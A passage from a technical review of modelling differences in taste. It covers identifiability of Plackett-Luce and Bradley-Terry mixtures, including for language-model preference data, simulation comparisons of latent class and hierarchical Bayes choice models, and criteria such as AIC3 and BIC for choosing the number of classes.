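Zhibing Zhao, Peter Piech and Lirong Xia proved in 2016 that a mixture of K Plackett-Luce models is not identifiable from full rankings of 2K − 1 or fewer options, so 2K − 1 is too few here, unlike before. With two classes, four options are the fewest that suffice. Counting parameters wouldn't have shown that three are too few, because the six possible rankings of three options give five free shares, and two classes have exactly five parameters.

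In this theorem, "not identifiable" means that some parameter values, but not necessarily all, have a double that produces the same rankings. Zhao, Piech and Xia also showed that with six or more options, almost all parameter values are identifiable if the number of classes does not exceed a limit, which grows quickly with the number of options. For eight options the limit is six classes, although with five or six classes some exceptional values have doubles.

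In 2019, Zhao and Xia extended the analysis to incomplete rankings. They found that two classes are identifiable if people report their top three options, or if each person makes a single choice from a set and the sets contain up to four options. This left open the case of pairs, where mirror-image classes are again a problem. If half the people have certain utilities and the other half have exactly the opposite ones, every pair splits 50–50. In 2022, Xiaomin Zhang and colleagues proved that two-class Bradley-Terry mixtures are nevertheless identifiable for almost all parameter values, provided there are enough options. At least five are needed, because with four options there are only six pairs but seven parameters.

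None of these theorems requires a person's separate answers to be linked. Each ranking or comparison could come from someone new.

### Longer rankings of language-model answers

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2016 theorem to language models and illustrates it with two populations, each made up of two equally large classes that rank four responses. The classes rank the responses ABCD and BADC in the first population, and ABDC and BACD in the second. If annotators rank only two or three responses at a time, both populations produce the same shares of every ranking, so annotators must rank all four to tell the populations apart.

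Linking each annotator's answers would make the two populations easier to separate. Suppose each annotator compares A with B and then C with D. Those who prefer A also prefer C in the first population, but prefer D in the second. Li and colleagues' model can't use this information because it assigns a class to each ranking separately, not to each annotator.

In a synthetic experiment, they gave each response one score per class and trained a small language model on rankings of two to eight responses from two to four classes. They checked how often the mixture assigned new rankings to the right class. With three or four classes, a mixture trained on pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing. Accuracy rose with the length of the rankings, and the mixture recovered the classes once each ranking had more than twice as many responses as there were classes.

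This pattern fits the theorem, but it combines two problems, learning the classes and assigning each ranking to one of them. A short ranking contains little information about its own class even if the analyst knows the classes perfectly. With four equally common classes, nobody could assign more than half of single comparisons correctly, because a comparison has only two outcomes and the best guess after each outcome is a single class. Random guessing gives 25%, so the mixture did fail to learn something, but part of the gain from longer rankings would have occurred even if the classes had been known.

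Their method, MoPLEx, lengthens rankings without asking annotators for more work. The base language model generates extra responses, and the algorithm places all of them below the responses that annotators ranked. Li and colleagues prove that such extended rankings identify the classes, but their proof assumes that the choice model produced the whole ranking, so that any response could have ended up near the top. No annotator saw the generated responses, and the algorithm always puts them last, so the positions of these responses contain no information about how annotators' tastes differ.

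The results on existing data sets are good all the same. On one with four rating criteria as the classes, MoPLEx assigned 71% of rankings to the right criterion, whereas three earlier methods based on pairwise comparisons managed about 27%. Li and colleagues had kept only the cases in which the criteria ranked responses differently, which makes the classes easier to separate. For predicting which of two responses ranks higher, the average accuracies were:

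| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 75.0% |
| MoPLEx with rankings split into pairs | 71.6% |
| MoPLEx without generated responses | 70.7% |
| MoPLEx with a single class | 65.5% |
| Earlier mixture methods | 58–61% |

Splitting the rankings or dropping the generated responses lowers performance by about four points, so most of the lead over earlier mixtures must come from something else. One reason may be that the theorem doesn't quite fit the setting. It gives every class a free utility for each option, whereas a language model scores the responses to thousands of prompts with one set of weights per class. This ties the utilities together, much as attributes do, and could make it possible to identify the classes from shorter rankings.

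### Can binary comparisons identify annotators' classes?

Chidambaram and colleagues make the broader claim that binary comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse user preferences, regardless of dataset size", and recommend asking annotators to choose among three responses. Raheja and Pochhi repeat this in their survey as a general claim about pairwise data. If true in general, it would contradict decades of econometric practice, in which analysts have routinely fitted latent class and mixed logit models to surveys where people choose repeatedly between two options.

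In the proof, half the population has taste coefficients β and the other half has −β, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever β is. This argument is correct for one comparison per person. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe the result as covering any finite number of comparisons per user, but the proof doesn't support that. Two comparisons from the same person are enough to reveal the difference, as in the opening example with mirror-image halves at 0.9 and 0.1.

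Two comparisons by the same person can replace the third option. When two answers differ in length by a small amount x, a person's probability of choosing the longer one exceeds one half by about βx/4. The share of people who choose the longer answer twice depends on the average square of this excess, which is about E[β²]x²/16. Later terms of the expansion give E[β⁴], E[β⁶] and so on, and single comparisons give E[β], E[β³] and the other odd moments. Two varied comparisons per person therefore identify the whole distribution of tastes, provided that the conditions of Fox and colleagues' theorem hold and a person's answers are independent given her tastes.

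Even single comparisons are enough if there is one attribute that everybody likes, because then no two people can have exactly opposite tastes. Suppose accuracy has a coefficient of 1 for all annotators. In one population, nobody cares about length. In the other, half the annotators have a length coefficient of +2 and half have −2. Choices between answers that differ only in length split 50–50 in both populations. But if one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, 73% of the first population choose it and only 61% of the second, because the annotators who dislike length mostly reject it. Economists often assume that nobody prefers to pay more, so price can serve the same purpose as accuracy does here.

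The results fit together once their assumptions are side by side:

| Result | Answers per person | Attributes known? | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | 2K − 1, linked | No | K classes, if K is known |
| Saravanan and colleagues | 2, linked | No | How much people differ, not the classes |
| Fox and colleagues | 1 choice among three or more | Yes | The distribution of tastes |
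| Zhao, Piech and Xia | 1 full ranking | No | Two classes, from four options |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | 1 comparison | No | Two classes, for almost all values |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, negative result | 1 comparison | Yes | Not the distribution, if tastes can mirror each other |
| Two varied comparisons | 2, linked | Yes | The distribution of tastes |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, positive result | As many as there are attributes, linked | Yes | One person's own tastes |

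Chidambaram and colleagues include the positive result in the last row but consider it impractical, because the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of attributes. That objection is fair if the analyst estimates each person's coefficients from her answers alone. But estimating the population's distribution of tastes doesn't require that growth, and once the analyst has that distribution, hierarchical Bayes can estimate each person's tastes from fewer answers than coefficients.

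They tested the value of a third option on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases describing a person, and the researchers used expectation-maximization to train one language model per class. With two phrases to choose from, the best models for the two opposite personalities predicted 52% and 55% of their choices, barely above chance. With three phrases, the figure was 58% for both. Models trained on a large sample with the true personalities known reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, which had no opposite, two phrases did slightly better than three (65% against 63%). The third option thus helped where the theory predicts, but the theorem assumes unlimited data, and the models didn't recover the classes well from this sample.

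Their other experiment used linked binary comparisons. They simulated users from four countries who each answered 32 poll questions, and trained four models without revealing the countries. The best model for each country predicted 71% to 77% of choices, within three points of models trained on the true country labels. But a single model for all users also came within three points of the models trained on the labels, so the experiment can't show whether 32 comparisons per user were enough to find the countries.

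## Which models recover known tastes best?

Marketing researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether classes or continuous distributions better describe differences in taste. Greg Allenby, Neeraj Arora and James Ginter argued in 1998 that tastes vary continuously and that classes are a convenience, and Allenby and Peter Rossi also favored continuous distributions. On this view, an analyst who sorts shoppers into, say, four levels of price sensitivity misses the people at the extremes. Critics of classes also pointed to the limit described earlier, that a latent class model's estimate for any person has to lie between its estimates for the classes.

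Greene and Hensher value latent classes because they avoid "possibly strong or unwarranted distributional assumptions", and Yuan, You and Boyle agree in *A guide to heterogeneity features captured by parametric and nonparametric mixing distributions* that analysts have little guidance on which distribution to use. Classes are also easier to act on, since a firm can design four products for four classes but rarely 600 products for 600 people. Michel Wedel and Wagner Kamakura stressed the robustness and practical use of classes, but wrote in 2000 that which approach suits which conditions "remains an empirical question".

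Several research teams have therefore compared the models on simulated data, where they know the true coefficients. Even then, the best model depends on whether the analyst wants to predict choices, recover each person's tastes or find the true groups.

Suppose annotators fall into two classes with mean coefficients of +2 and −2 on length, and the standard deviation within each class is 1. A two-class model can find both groups, put nearly everyone in the right one and predict most choices. But its estimates of individual tastes will typically be off by about 1, because it gives all members of a class nearly the same coefficient. A hierarchical model with a single normal distribution can estimate a person's coefficient more accurately if that person has made many choices, but it doesn't identify the groups.

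### A contest with ratings

Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, compared the two approaches on simulated ratings, not choices. Each data set contained 150 simulated consumers who rated 18 or 27 product profiles with six attributes of three levels each. Thirteen coefficients, including a constant, described each consumer's tastes.

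Andrews and colleagues drew each class's average part-worths at random and then added a smaller random amount for each consumer, so members of a class had similar but not identical tastes. This broke the assumptions of both models. The latent class model assumes that everyone in a class has the same tastes, and their version of hierarchical Bayes assumed that tastes across all consumers follow a single bell curve. The main experiment covered 128 conditions, made by combining two settings for each of seven features. These included the number of classes (two or three), their sizes, the distance between them and the share of variance in the ratings that was noise (5% or 35%). They chose the number of classes for the latent class model with BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

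They measured recovery by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between estimated and true part-worths:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Latent classes | 0.297 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.326 |
| A separate regression for each consumer | 0.784 |
| One regression for everybody | 1.134 |

The true part-worths had a standard deviation of 1.132 across consumers, so the pooled regression did about as well as expected from giving everyone the average. The difference between latent classes and hierarchical Bayes was not statistically significant. The two models also predicted the ratings of eight further profiles about equally well.

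The separate regressions fitted the ratings best but recovered the part-worths poorly. When 35% of the variance was noise, a model with the right coefficients would have explained about 65% of the variance, but the separate regressions explained 81%. With only 18 or 27 ratings for 13 coefficients, least squares can fit the coefficients to noise in the ratings. The separate regressions had an average error of 1.173 in these noisy data sets, slightly worse than the 1.125 of the pooled regression, which ignores differences between people. Hierarchical Bayes explained 68% of the variance, because shrinkage kept each person's estimates from following the noise so closely.

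### Where each approach won

The similar overall averages of latent classes and hierarchical Bayes hide some large differences:

| Condition | Latent classes | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.283 | 0.295 |
| Three classes | 0.310 | 0.356 |
| Classes close together | 0.287 | 0.268 |
| Classes far apart | 0.306 | 0.383 |
| 5% noise | 0.279 | 0.237 |
| 35% noise | 0.314 | 0.415 |

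Differences of less than about 0.042 in this table aren't statistically significant. Latent class models therefore had a clear advantage when there were three classes, when the classes were far apart, and when ratings were noisy, while hierarchical Bayes had a narrow advantage when ratings had little noise.

Andrews and colleagues couldn't explain why noise hurt hierarchical Bayes so much more than the latent class model. A likely reason is that a latent class model only needs enough data to identify each person's class, and 18 noisy ratings can be enough. For example, suppose a part-worth has class means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 0.075 within each class, the average in the experiment. With the correct class means and everyone in the right class, the latent class model's error is 0.27 however noisy the ratings are. Shrinking each person's own estimate towards a single centre gives an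 error of 0.22 when that estimate has a sampling variance of 0.05, but 0.58 when the sampling variance is 0.5. Hierarchical Bayes can reduce the 0.58 by using correlations between part-worths, but it then has to estimate 91 variances and covariances from 150 people.

Moving the classes further apart in this experiment also added noise. Andrews and colleagues separated the classes by doubling all the part-worths, which quadrupled the noise variance because they had set the noise as a fixed share of the total variance. They suggested that the extra noise might partly explain why hierarchical Bayes did worse when the classes were further apart.

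A more serious concern is that members of the same class differed so little. Differences within classes made up about 12% of the variance in part-worths when the classes were close together and 3% when they were far apart. A model could therefore recover most of the variation by finding the classes and ignoring the differences within them. The latent class model's average error was 0.297, only slightly above the typical spread within a class of 0.27.

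Andrews and colleagues also generated 16 data sets with a single class, which they left out of the statistical tests. In these, the part-worths varied around one centre with a standard deviation of 0.269. The latent class model had an average error of 0.268, so it recovered almost nothing of the differences between people. A version of hierarchical Bayes that used a fatter-tailed distribution than the normal had an error of 0.214, about a fifth lower. If real tastes vary continuously around one centre, as Allenby's side of the dispute suggests, these 16 data sets are more relevant than the other 128.

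Even where latent classes had the smallest errors, they understated how much people differ. On average, the true part-worths covered a range of 3.2, the hierarchical Bayes estimates 2.9 and the latent class estimates 2.0. A firm needs accurate estimates of the extremes if it wants to know how many customers have a price coefficient beyond some threshold, or how wide a range of products to offer. The latent class estimates could mislead such a firm even though they are as accurate as the others on average.

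### From ratings to choices

Choices contain less information than ratings, so *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete versus Continuous Representations* (Andrews, Ainslie and Currim, 2002) repeated the comparison with logit models. Overall, the two approaches again recovered tastes and predicted new choices about equally well.

Doubling everyone's part-worths in a logit moves the classes further apart, but it also makes choices more consistent. The usual solution, which later simulations copied, is to start from one shared set of part-worths and add or subtract an amount at random for each class. The classes then differ in what they like, while the amount of noise stays similar across experimental conditions.

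Thomas Otter, Regina Tüchler and Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter reported a less even result in 2004, also using ratings. Latent classes did better when the true distribution of tastes consisted of separate points, and a continuous distribution did better when the true one was continuous. When there were few data on each person, however, latent classes recovered tastes and predicted better. This fits the explanation above, since a few answers may be enough to identify someone's class but not their exact position within it. The result also weakens the case for hierarchical Bayes with a single normal distribution when each person gives only a few answers.

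### A larger simulation with choices

The broadest simulation of choices, from 2023, compared five models on 240 data sets of 600 respondents each. The respondents belonged to two, three or four classes, with some variation within each. Each respondent had 12, 27 or 48 part-worths and made between 16 and 100 choices. The researchers estimated every model by Bayesian methods, so differences in estimation method couldn't affect the comparison much.

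| Model | Error of part-worths | Error of predicted utilities | True part-worths inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayes, one normal | 1.65 | 4.20 | 74.6% |
| Latent classes | 2.16 | 5.40 | 1.4% |
| Single logit | 2.47 | 6.28 | 2.1% |
| Mixture of normals | 2.61 | 6.35 | 58.5% |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 3.09 | 7.47 | 62.3% |

The single normal had the smallest errors, and the researchers called it the clear winner. They had expected the two mixtures to do better, because only these allow for both separate groups and differences within them. The latent class model's intervals almost never contained a person's true part-worths, because those intervals reflect only the uncertainty about a class's coefficients and leave out the differences between its members.

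The four models that allow for differences in taste performed almost equally well on other measures. Their estimates all had correlations above 0.95 with the true part-worths, and each predicted about 83% of held-out choices. A correlation ignores the overall size of the coefficients, so it stays high even if a model estimates all of someone's part-worths at twice their true size. The large errors in the table therefore probably come mostly from getting the size wrong, and much less from misjudging what people prefer.

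The design made the size of the coefficients hard to estimate. The shared part-worths ranged from −5 to +5, so with six attributes the difference in utility between two options had a standard deviation of about 10. In a logit, the random part of that difference has a standard deviation of only 1.8. A respondent would pick the better of two such options about 95% of the time, and doubling all her coefficients would raise this only to about 97%. Because the choices contain so little information about the size of the coefficients, the priors have a large influence on the estimates. The ranking by absolute error may therefore depend more on those priors than on whether a model uses classes or bell curves.

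The error measure also put the flexible models at a disadvantage, because it averaged the errors of individual posterior draws instead of taking the error of each person's average estimate. If a model's uncertainty is well calibrated, a random draw has an error about 1.4 times as large as the average estimate does. This inflates the error of a mixture with wide intervals but barely affects a latent class model with very narrow ones. Hierarchical Bayes beat latent classes despite this handicap, so that part of the result looks solid for data with many choices per person.

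The mixture of normals did much better when the researchers gave it the true number of classes. Its error fell from 2.61 to 1.83, close to the single normal's 1.65, and it predicted 85.1% of the held-out choices, compared with 83.2% for the single normal. Its poor results in the table came largely from using too many classes. An analyst with real data doesn't know the true number, so the single normal may still be the safer choice.

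Other evidence is more favourable to flexible models. The Dirichlet process mixture, the worst at recovery in this simulation, had predicted choices best in the 11 real surveys that Voleti and colleagues compared. Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, also found an advantage in modelling both distinct groups and differences within them. Their method divides the population in several ways, estimates individual tastes under each division, and picks the division that predicts held-out data best. It did better than latent classes and a Bayesian model with normal distributions in simulations and on three real data sets.

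Chen and colleagues were testing their own method, though. In 1995, Douglas Carroll and Paul Green had suggested that researchers with no stake in the outcome should run such comparisons, since developers know how to get the best results from their own model and may put less effort into the others.

### Finding the groups

The models ranked in almost the opposite order when the aim was to find the number of classes in the same 240 data sets. The researchers fitted each model with two to six classes, scored the fit with a penalty for complexity, and looked for the point where adding another class stopped improving the score much. With the latent class logit, this method found the right number in 82% of the data sets. It succeeded in all 120 with classes of equal size and in 76 of the 120 with classes of unequal size.

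The mixture of normals found the right number of groups in only 2% of data sets, and the Dirichlet process mixture in 14%. Other ways of choosing the number raised the mixture of normals to between 9% and 38%. These models can use several normals to describe the shape of one group, so a model with too many normals doesn't necessarily describe the population poorly. But a manager who treated each normal as a market segment would plan for segments that don't exist.

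Hierarchical Bayes with a single normal distribution has no classes, but its individual estimates sometimes revealed the groups. In one data set with three well-separated classes, a plot of these estimates showed three peaks. This is possible because a person's estimate shrinks only weakly toward the population mean when they have made many informative choices. The estimated population distribution still had a single peak, so simulating new customers from it would place many of them between the groups, where there are hardly any real customers.

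The researchers checked how much this matters for predicting new people's choices. They fitted both models to 400 respondents from one data set with well-separated classes, then used the estimated population distributions to predict the choices of 200 others. The single normal predicted 82.5% correctly and the mixture of normals 82.3%. This is only weak evidence that the shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because the researchers built all the classes from one set of shared part-worths, so the groups agreed on most of what makes an option attractive. If groups want opposite things, as in the example of answer length, predicting a new person's choices depends much more on modeling the groups correctly.

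A model that finds the right number of classes may still put people in the wrong ones. *Preference-based Segments from Mixed Logit, Latent Class, and Latent Class Mixed Logit* (Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin, 2025) tests how accurately each model sorts people in simulated populations with different numbers of groups. The latent class logit was best only when there were two groups. With more varied tastes, estimating each person's coefficients and forming groups from those worked better, even when the coefficients came from a latent class logit.

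That last result is surprising, because those coefficients are weighted averages of the class coefficients and can't contain more information about a person than her class probabilities do. If the model were right and its estimates exact, no rule could assign more people correctly on average than choosing each person's most probable class. The other method's advantage therefore suggests that the estimated classes were inaccurate when there were many groups.

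All these tests assume that groups exist. If tastes vary continuously, the number of classes depends only on how closely the analyst wants to approximate the distribution, and more data will usually justify more classes.

### Roads in New Zealand and monorails in Osaka

On real data, researchers can compare fit and predictions but not recovery. Greene and Hensher fitted a mixed logit and a three-class model to the road choices of the 274 New Zealand drivers from earlier sections, who each chose 16 times between a two-lane road and two kinds of four-lane road:

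| | Single logit | Mixed logit | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood | −4,095.2 | −3,594.6 | −3,532.9 |
| Mean value of an hour on the two-lane road (NZ dollars) | 2.5 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Fall in the two-lane road's share if it takes 50% longer (percentage points) | 4.6 | 9.3 | 3.0 |

The mean of 3.6 dollars is the average of the three classes' values, weighted by their shares. The mixed logit gives a value twice as high and predicts a loss of traffic three times as large. For individual drivers and choices, one model's predicted probabilities of taking the two-lane road explained only 36% of the variance in the other's. A planner deciding whether to widen the road could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two models, even though both fit far better than a single logit.

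Greene and Hensher considered the overall comparison inconclusive, although the latent class model fitted better by 62 points. It had 23 parameters, while the mixed logit had seven. BIC penalizes each parameter by half the logarithm of the sample size. The penalty for the 16 extra parameters is 45 points if the sample size is the number of drivers, which favors the latent class model, and 67 points if it is the number of choices, which favors the mixed logit.

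The two models also differed in which coefficients could vary. The mixed logit let only the coefficients on travel time vary, and fixed their spread in proportion to their means. The latent class model let every coefficient vary, including the one on cost. In their other analysis of the same drivers, Hensher and Greene had gained more than 270 points by letting the cost coefficient vary in a mixed logit. That gain is more than four times the gap between the two models here, though it might not carry over because that analysis used a different set of coefficients.

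Shen, Sakata and Hashimoto (2006) took up Greene and Hensher's call for more comparisons in *A Comparison between Latent Class Model and Mixed Logit Model*. They surveyed residents of two areas of Osaka about travelling by monorail, car or bus. In each survey, more than 450 people made eight choices each. A latent class model with three classes fitted much better than a mixed logit in both surveys, with log likelihoods of −1,955 against −2,321 in one and −1,714 against −2,391 in the other. Shen and colleagues concluded that the latent class model was superior.

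Their estimates suggest a more specific reason. The mixed logit let the coefficients on travel time and frequency vary, but gave everybody the same basic liking for each mode of transport. The latent class model let this vary too. In the first survey, the largest class, with 59% of people, had such a low constant for the car that its members almost never chose it. Another class, with 14%, almost always took the monorail. People like this would be easy to recognise from eight choices, but a mixed logit with the same constants for everyone cannot describe them well. The test would have been fairer if Shen and colleagues had let those constants vary in both models.

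### Points on a line or a bell curve

*A systematic comparison of continuous and discrete mixture models* (Hess, Bierlaire and Polak, 2007) came closer to comparing only the shapes of taste distributions. It used a Danish survey in which car travellers repeatedly chose between a cheap, slow journey and a faster, more expensive one. In each model, the only taste that varied was the logarithm of the value of travel time, which either followed a normal distribution or took two or three separate values.

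The researchers fitted the models separately for six purposes of travel, such as commuting and shopping. After an adjustment for the number of parameters, the model with two values fitted best for all six, but its advantage over the normal distribution was small. The two gave similar average values of time. For shopping trips, the averages were 33 and 30 Danish kroner an hour, compared with 20 from a single logit. They differed most clearly in computing time, because the normal distribution needed simulation and took about one to two minutes, while the model with two values took one or two seconds.

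Before fitting, Hess and colleagues removed a small number of people who never traded time against money. Some of them may have had extreme tastes, which the two distributions would have represented differently. One can use a separate value for people who would pay hardly anything to save time, while the other, a normal distribution, has to widen to include them.

They then simulated choices for the same kind of survey, with 1,347 travellers. Everybody had a cost coefficient of −1, while the coefficient on travel time followed one of four distributions:

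| True distribution of the time coefficient | Log likelihood with a normal | Log likelihood with separate values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | −4,122.2 | −4,007.1 | 2 |
| Three values | −4,155.7 | −4,121.0 | 3 |
| One normal | −3,913.9 | −3,908.6 | 6 |
| Two normals | −4,406.1 | −4,363.2 | 5 |

Separate values fitted better in every row, but in the third row they used 13 parameters and the normal used three. After adjusting for the number of parameters, the normal did very slightly better in that row, as expected when the true distribution is normal. In the last row, the separate values also showed that the distribution had two peaks, which a single normal cannot represent.

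Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution did little harm for many purposes. When the true distribution had two values, the value of an hour had a mean of 37.5 kroner and a standard deviation of 13.3, and the normal model estimated 37.8 and 12.8. A planner who needs only the average value of time for a cost-benefit study could have used either model, but would also need the right shape to predict how many travellers would pay a given toll.

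Hess and colleagues give each coefficient its own list of values and probabilities, so these values aren't quite the same as latent classes. Two values for time and two for cost make four combinations. This can describe many kinds of people with few parameters, but it assumes that a person's sensitivity to time is unrelated to her sensitivity to cost. *Attribute-Level Heterogeneity* (Ebbes, Liechty and Grewal, 2015) also gives every coefficient its own finite mixture, and presents the approach as a "strong contender" against mixtures of normals.

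In the simulated data with two values for the time coefficient, the model with normal distributions estimated that the cost coefficient varied too, although it was the same for everybody. An analyst could easily miss this error, because the estimated standard deviation of 0.21 appeared highly statistically significant. A normal distribution couldn't reproduce the two groups, and letting the cost coefficient vary made up for some of the misfit.

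The reverse also happened when the time coefficient followed a normal distribution. Models with fewer than five separate values for it found differences in the cost coefficient that didn't exist. These differences disappeared as Hess and colleagues added more values for time. An analyst who finds that people differ in their sensitivity to price can run the same check by giving the other coefficients a more flexible distribution and seeing whether the differences remain.

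## How many classes should a model have?

An analyst can't choose the number of classes by fit alone, because adding a class never lowers the maximum log likelihood. In practice the extra class fits chance patterns in the sample, so the log likelihood rises even if no such class exists in the population. The analyst has to decide whether it has risen by more than chance would explain.

### Testing one class against two

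For most models, statisticians choose between a smaller and a larger version with a likelihood ratio test. They fit both, double the difference in log likelihood, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. The theory requires that the smaller model correspond to a single point inside the larger model's range of parameter values.

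A one-class model corresponds to many points in the two-class model. If the second class has a share of zero, its coefficients can take any values without affecting the fit. If both classes have the same coefficients, the share can take any value without affecting it. A share of zero also lies at the edge of the permitted range. The chi-squared distribution used in the ordinary test therefore doesn't apply, and *Sample- and segment-size specific Model Selection in Mixture Regression Analysis* (Sarstedt, 2006) treats it as well known that the test is unsuitable.

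The test can be far off even in a small case. Suppose everybody answers the same yes-or-no question twice. One class has one parameter and two classes have three, so the ordinary test at the 5% level requires a doubled difference in log-likelihood of at least 5.99. But a second class improves the fit only if people's two answers agree more often than chance would predict. If there is only one class, that happens in about half of large samples, and in the other half the difference is zero. The correct threshold is therefore 2.71. An analyst who uses 5.99 will wrongly report a second class in only 0.7% of samples, instead of the intended 5%, and will miss many real ones.

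The opposite error, finding too many classes, is also possible. John Hartigan showed in 1985 that, for mixtures of normal distributions whose means can be any distance apart, the doubled difference grows without limit as the sample grows, even if there is only one class. Any fixed threshold then produces false classes in large samples.

Geoffrey McLachlan's bootstrap version of the test, from 1987, replaces the chi-squared distribution with simulated data:

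1. Fit the model with K classes and with K + 1 classes, and double the difference in log likelihood.
2. Simulate new choices from the fitted K-class model, for the same number of people and the same questions.
3. Fit both models to the simulated choices and double the difference again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 99 times, and see how often the simulated difference is at least as large as the real one.

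If this happens in no more than four of the 99 simulations, the analyst rejects K classes at the 5% level and then tests K + 1 against K + 2. In the two-answer example, about half of the simulated differences would be zero and about 5% would exceed 2.71, so the procedure produces the right threshold automatically.

The test takes a lot of computing. If each fit needs 20 sets of starting values to avoid local optima, testing two classes against three takes nearly 4,000 estimations. Using fewer starts for the simulated data than for the real data is risky, because the larger model may stop at a poor local optimum more often in the simulations. The simulated differences in fit would then be too small, making the real difference look more impressive than it is.

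Sarstedt also describes a quicker alternative, the Lo-Mendell-Rubin test, which uses an approximate distribution for the difference. He reports that the test's mathematical basis is disputed. He reviewed 32 marketing articles published between 2000 and 2006, and none used a test to choose the number of classes.

### Penalties for extra parameters

Most analysts instead compare models with an information criterion, which adds a penalty for complexity to the measure of fit. They fit models with different numbers of classes and keep the one with the lowest score. With ln L for the log likelihood, k for the number of parameters and n for the sample size, the usual criteria are:

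- AIC = −2 ln L + 2k
- AIC3 = −2 ln L + 3k
- BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n
- CAIC = −2 ln L + k (ln n + 1)
- ICL = −2 ln L + k ln n + 2E

Hirotugu Akaike designed AIC to pick the model that would predict new data best. Its penalty of 2 per parameter relies on the same large-sample theory as the likelihood ratio test, so it has no firm basis for counting classes. Hamparsum Bozdogan proposed AIC3, which has a heavier penalty, in 1994, and the evidence for it comes mostly from simulations. BIC, which Gideon Schwarz derived in 1978, approximates a Bayesian comparison of the models. Its penalty per parameter grows with the sample, and under suitable conditions BIC selects the true number of classes in large enough samples if the model is otherwise correct.

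ICL adds a penalty for uncertainty about who belongs where. E is the entropy of the posterior class probabilities,

E = −Σₙ Σₛ pₙₛ ln pₙₛ

where pₙₛ is person n's posterior probability of belonging to class s. A person with posteriors of 0.99 and 0.01 adds 0.11 to the score, while one with 0.75 and 0.25 adds 1.12. With 300 such people, the total is 34 in the first case and 337 in the second. Two overlapping classes may thus be well worth having by BIC and not by ICL. Some versions of ICL use only the probability of each person's most likely class.

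All these formulas depend on counting parameters, which makes them hard to apply to neural reward models with millions of weights.

### People or answers?

As with the New Zealand drivers, the penalty in BIC depends on whether the analyst counts people or answers, and the same goes for CAIC. In the ratings experiment of Andrews and colleagues, each additional class brought 15 parameters: 12 part-worths, an intercept, a noise variance and a class share. Their smaller data sets had 150 people with 18 answers each, or 2,700 answers. For a further class to improve the score, the log likelihood has to rise by at least this much:

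| Criterion | n = 150 people | n = 2,700 answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| AIC3 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| BIC | 37.6 | 59.3 |
| CAIC | 45.1 | 66.8 |

The BIC figures are half of 15 × ln n, where n can be the number of people or the number of answers. A class that raises the log likelihood by 50 points passes only if n is the number of people.

The usual theoretical argument favours counting people rather than answers as n in BIC. BIC assumes n independent observations, and one person's answers aren't independent, because they all come from the same class. *Determining the number of components in mixture regression models* (Brochado and Martins, 2020) follows this convention and defines n as the number of people or other units observed repeatedly. The argument isn't conclusive, since every answer helps to estimate a class's coefficients, even though only additional people help to estimate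 its share. Large-sample theory doesn't settle the matter either. If each person gives 18 answers, the two versions' penalties per parameter always differ by ln 18, which becomes unimportant as the number of people grows but still matters a good deal with 150 people. Counting people is a reasonable default, but if the two versions of BIC disagree, the analyst should report that the data don't settle the number of classes.

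Published studies seldom explain their choice of criterion. Of Sarstedt's 32 articles, 25 used BIC, and 28 gave no reason for their choice. Tuma and Decker (2013), in *Finite Mixture Models in Market Segmentation*, found that 87% of 108 articles published since 2000 also gave no reason. The average article reported 3.5 classes.

### Which criterion counts best?

Rick Andrews and Imran Currim ran the main test for latent class logits, published in the Journal of Marketing Research in 2003. They simulated supermarket purchases by households from a known number of classes and varied seven features of the market, which Tuma and Decker list:

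| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 or 3 |
| Average distance between the classes' coefficients | 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 |
| Households | 100 or 300 |
| Average purchases per household | 5 or 10 |
| Brands to choose from | 3 or 6 |
| Variance of the random part of utility | The logit's usual 1.645, or 50% more |
| Share of the smallest class | 5–10%, 10–20% or 20–30% |

These settings make 288 combinations, with three data sets for each, or 864 in total. AIC3 gave the right number of classes most often, and did so under nearly all conditions. Marketing researchers hardly ever used it at the time, and Tuma and Decker found that it was still rare a decade later.

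Andrews and Currim ran a companion study with ratings, in which AIC3 again performed best. Becker, Ringle and colleagues (2014), in *How collinearity affects mixture regression results*, quote the companion study's figures for AIC, which selected the right number of classes in 59% of data sets, too few in 10% and too many in 30%. In both of Andrews and Currim's studies, extra classes distorted the estimated coefficients more than missing ones did.

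Brochado and Martins later compared 26 criteria on 7,776 simulated data sets, again using ratings and two or three true classes:

| Criterion | Too few classes | Right number | Too many classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 11% | 63% | 26% |
| AIC3 | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| BIC | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| CAIC | 43% | 55% | 2% |
| ICL | 28% | 70% | 2% |

A light penalty leads to overcounting and a heavy one to undercounting, and AIC3's penalty lies in between. ICL is BIC plus a further penalty, so it should usually report fewer classes than BIC, yet here it undercounted less often. In the much larger simulation by Becker and colleagues, ICL undercounted more often than BIC, as expected (62% of data sets against 52%), so ICL's second place above is hard to rely on.

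The simulations that favor AIC3 are less independent than they look, because the later ones copied much of Andrews and Currim's design, including samples of 100 or 300 people. AIC3's penalty per parameter doesn't grow with sample size, which is a weakness in larger samples. When Becker and colleagues went from 100 people with five answers each to 300 people with ten, AIC3's success rate rose from 41% to 72%, but it still chose too many classes in about a tenth of data sets. BIC's success rate rose from 29% to 66%, and it almost never chose too many classes at either size. The case for BIC is stronger with thousands of people than these averages suggest.

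### Small classes and attributes that move together

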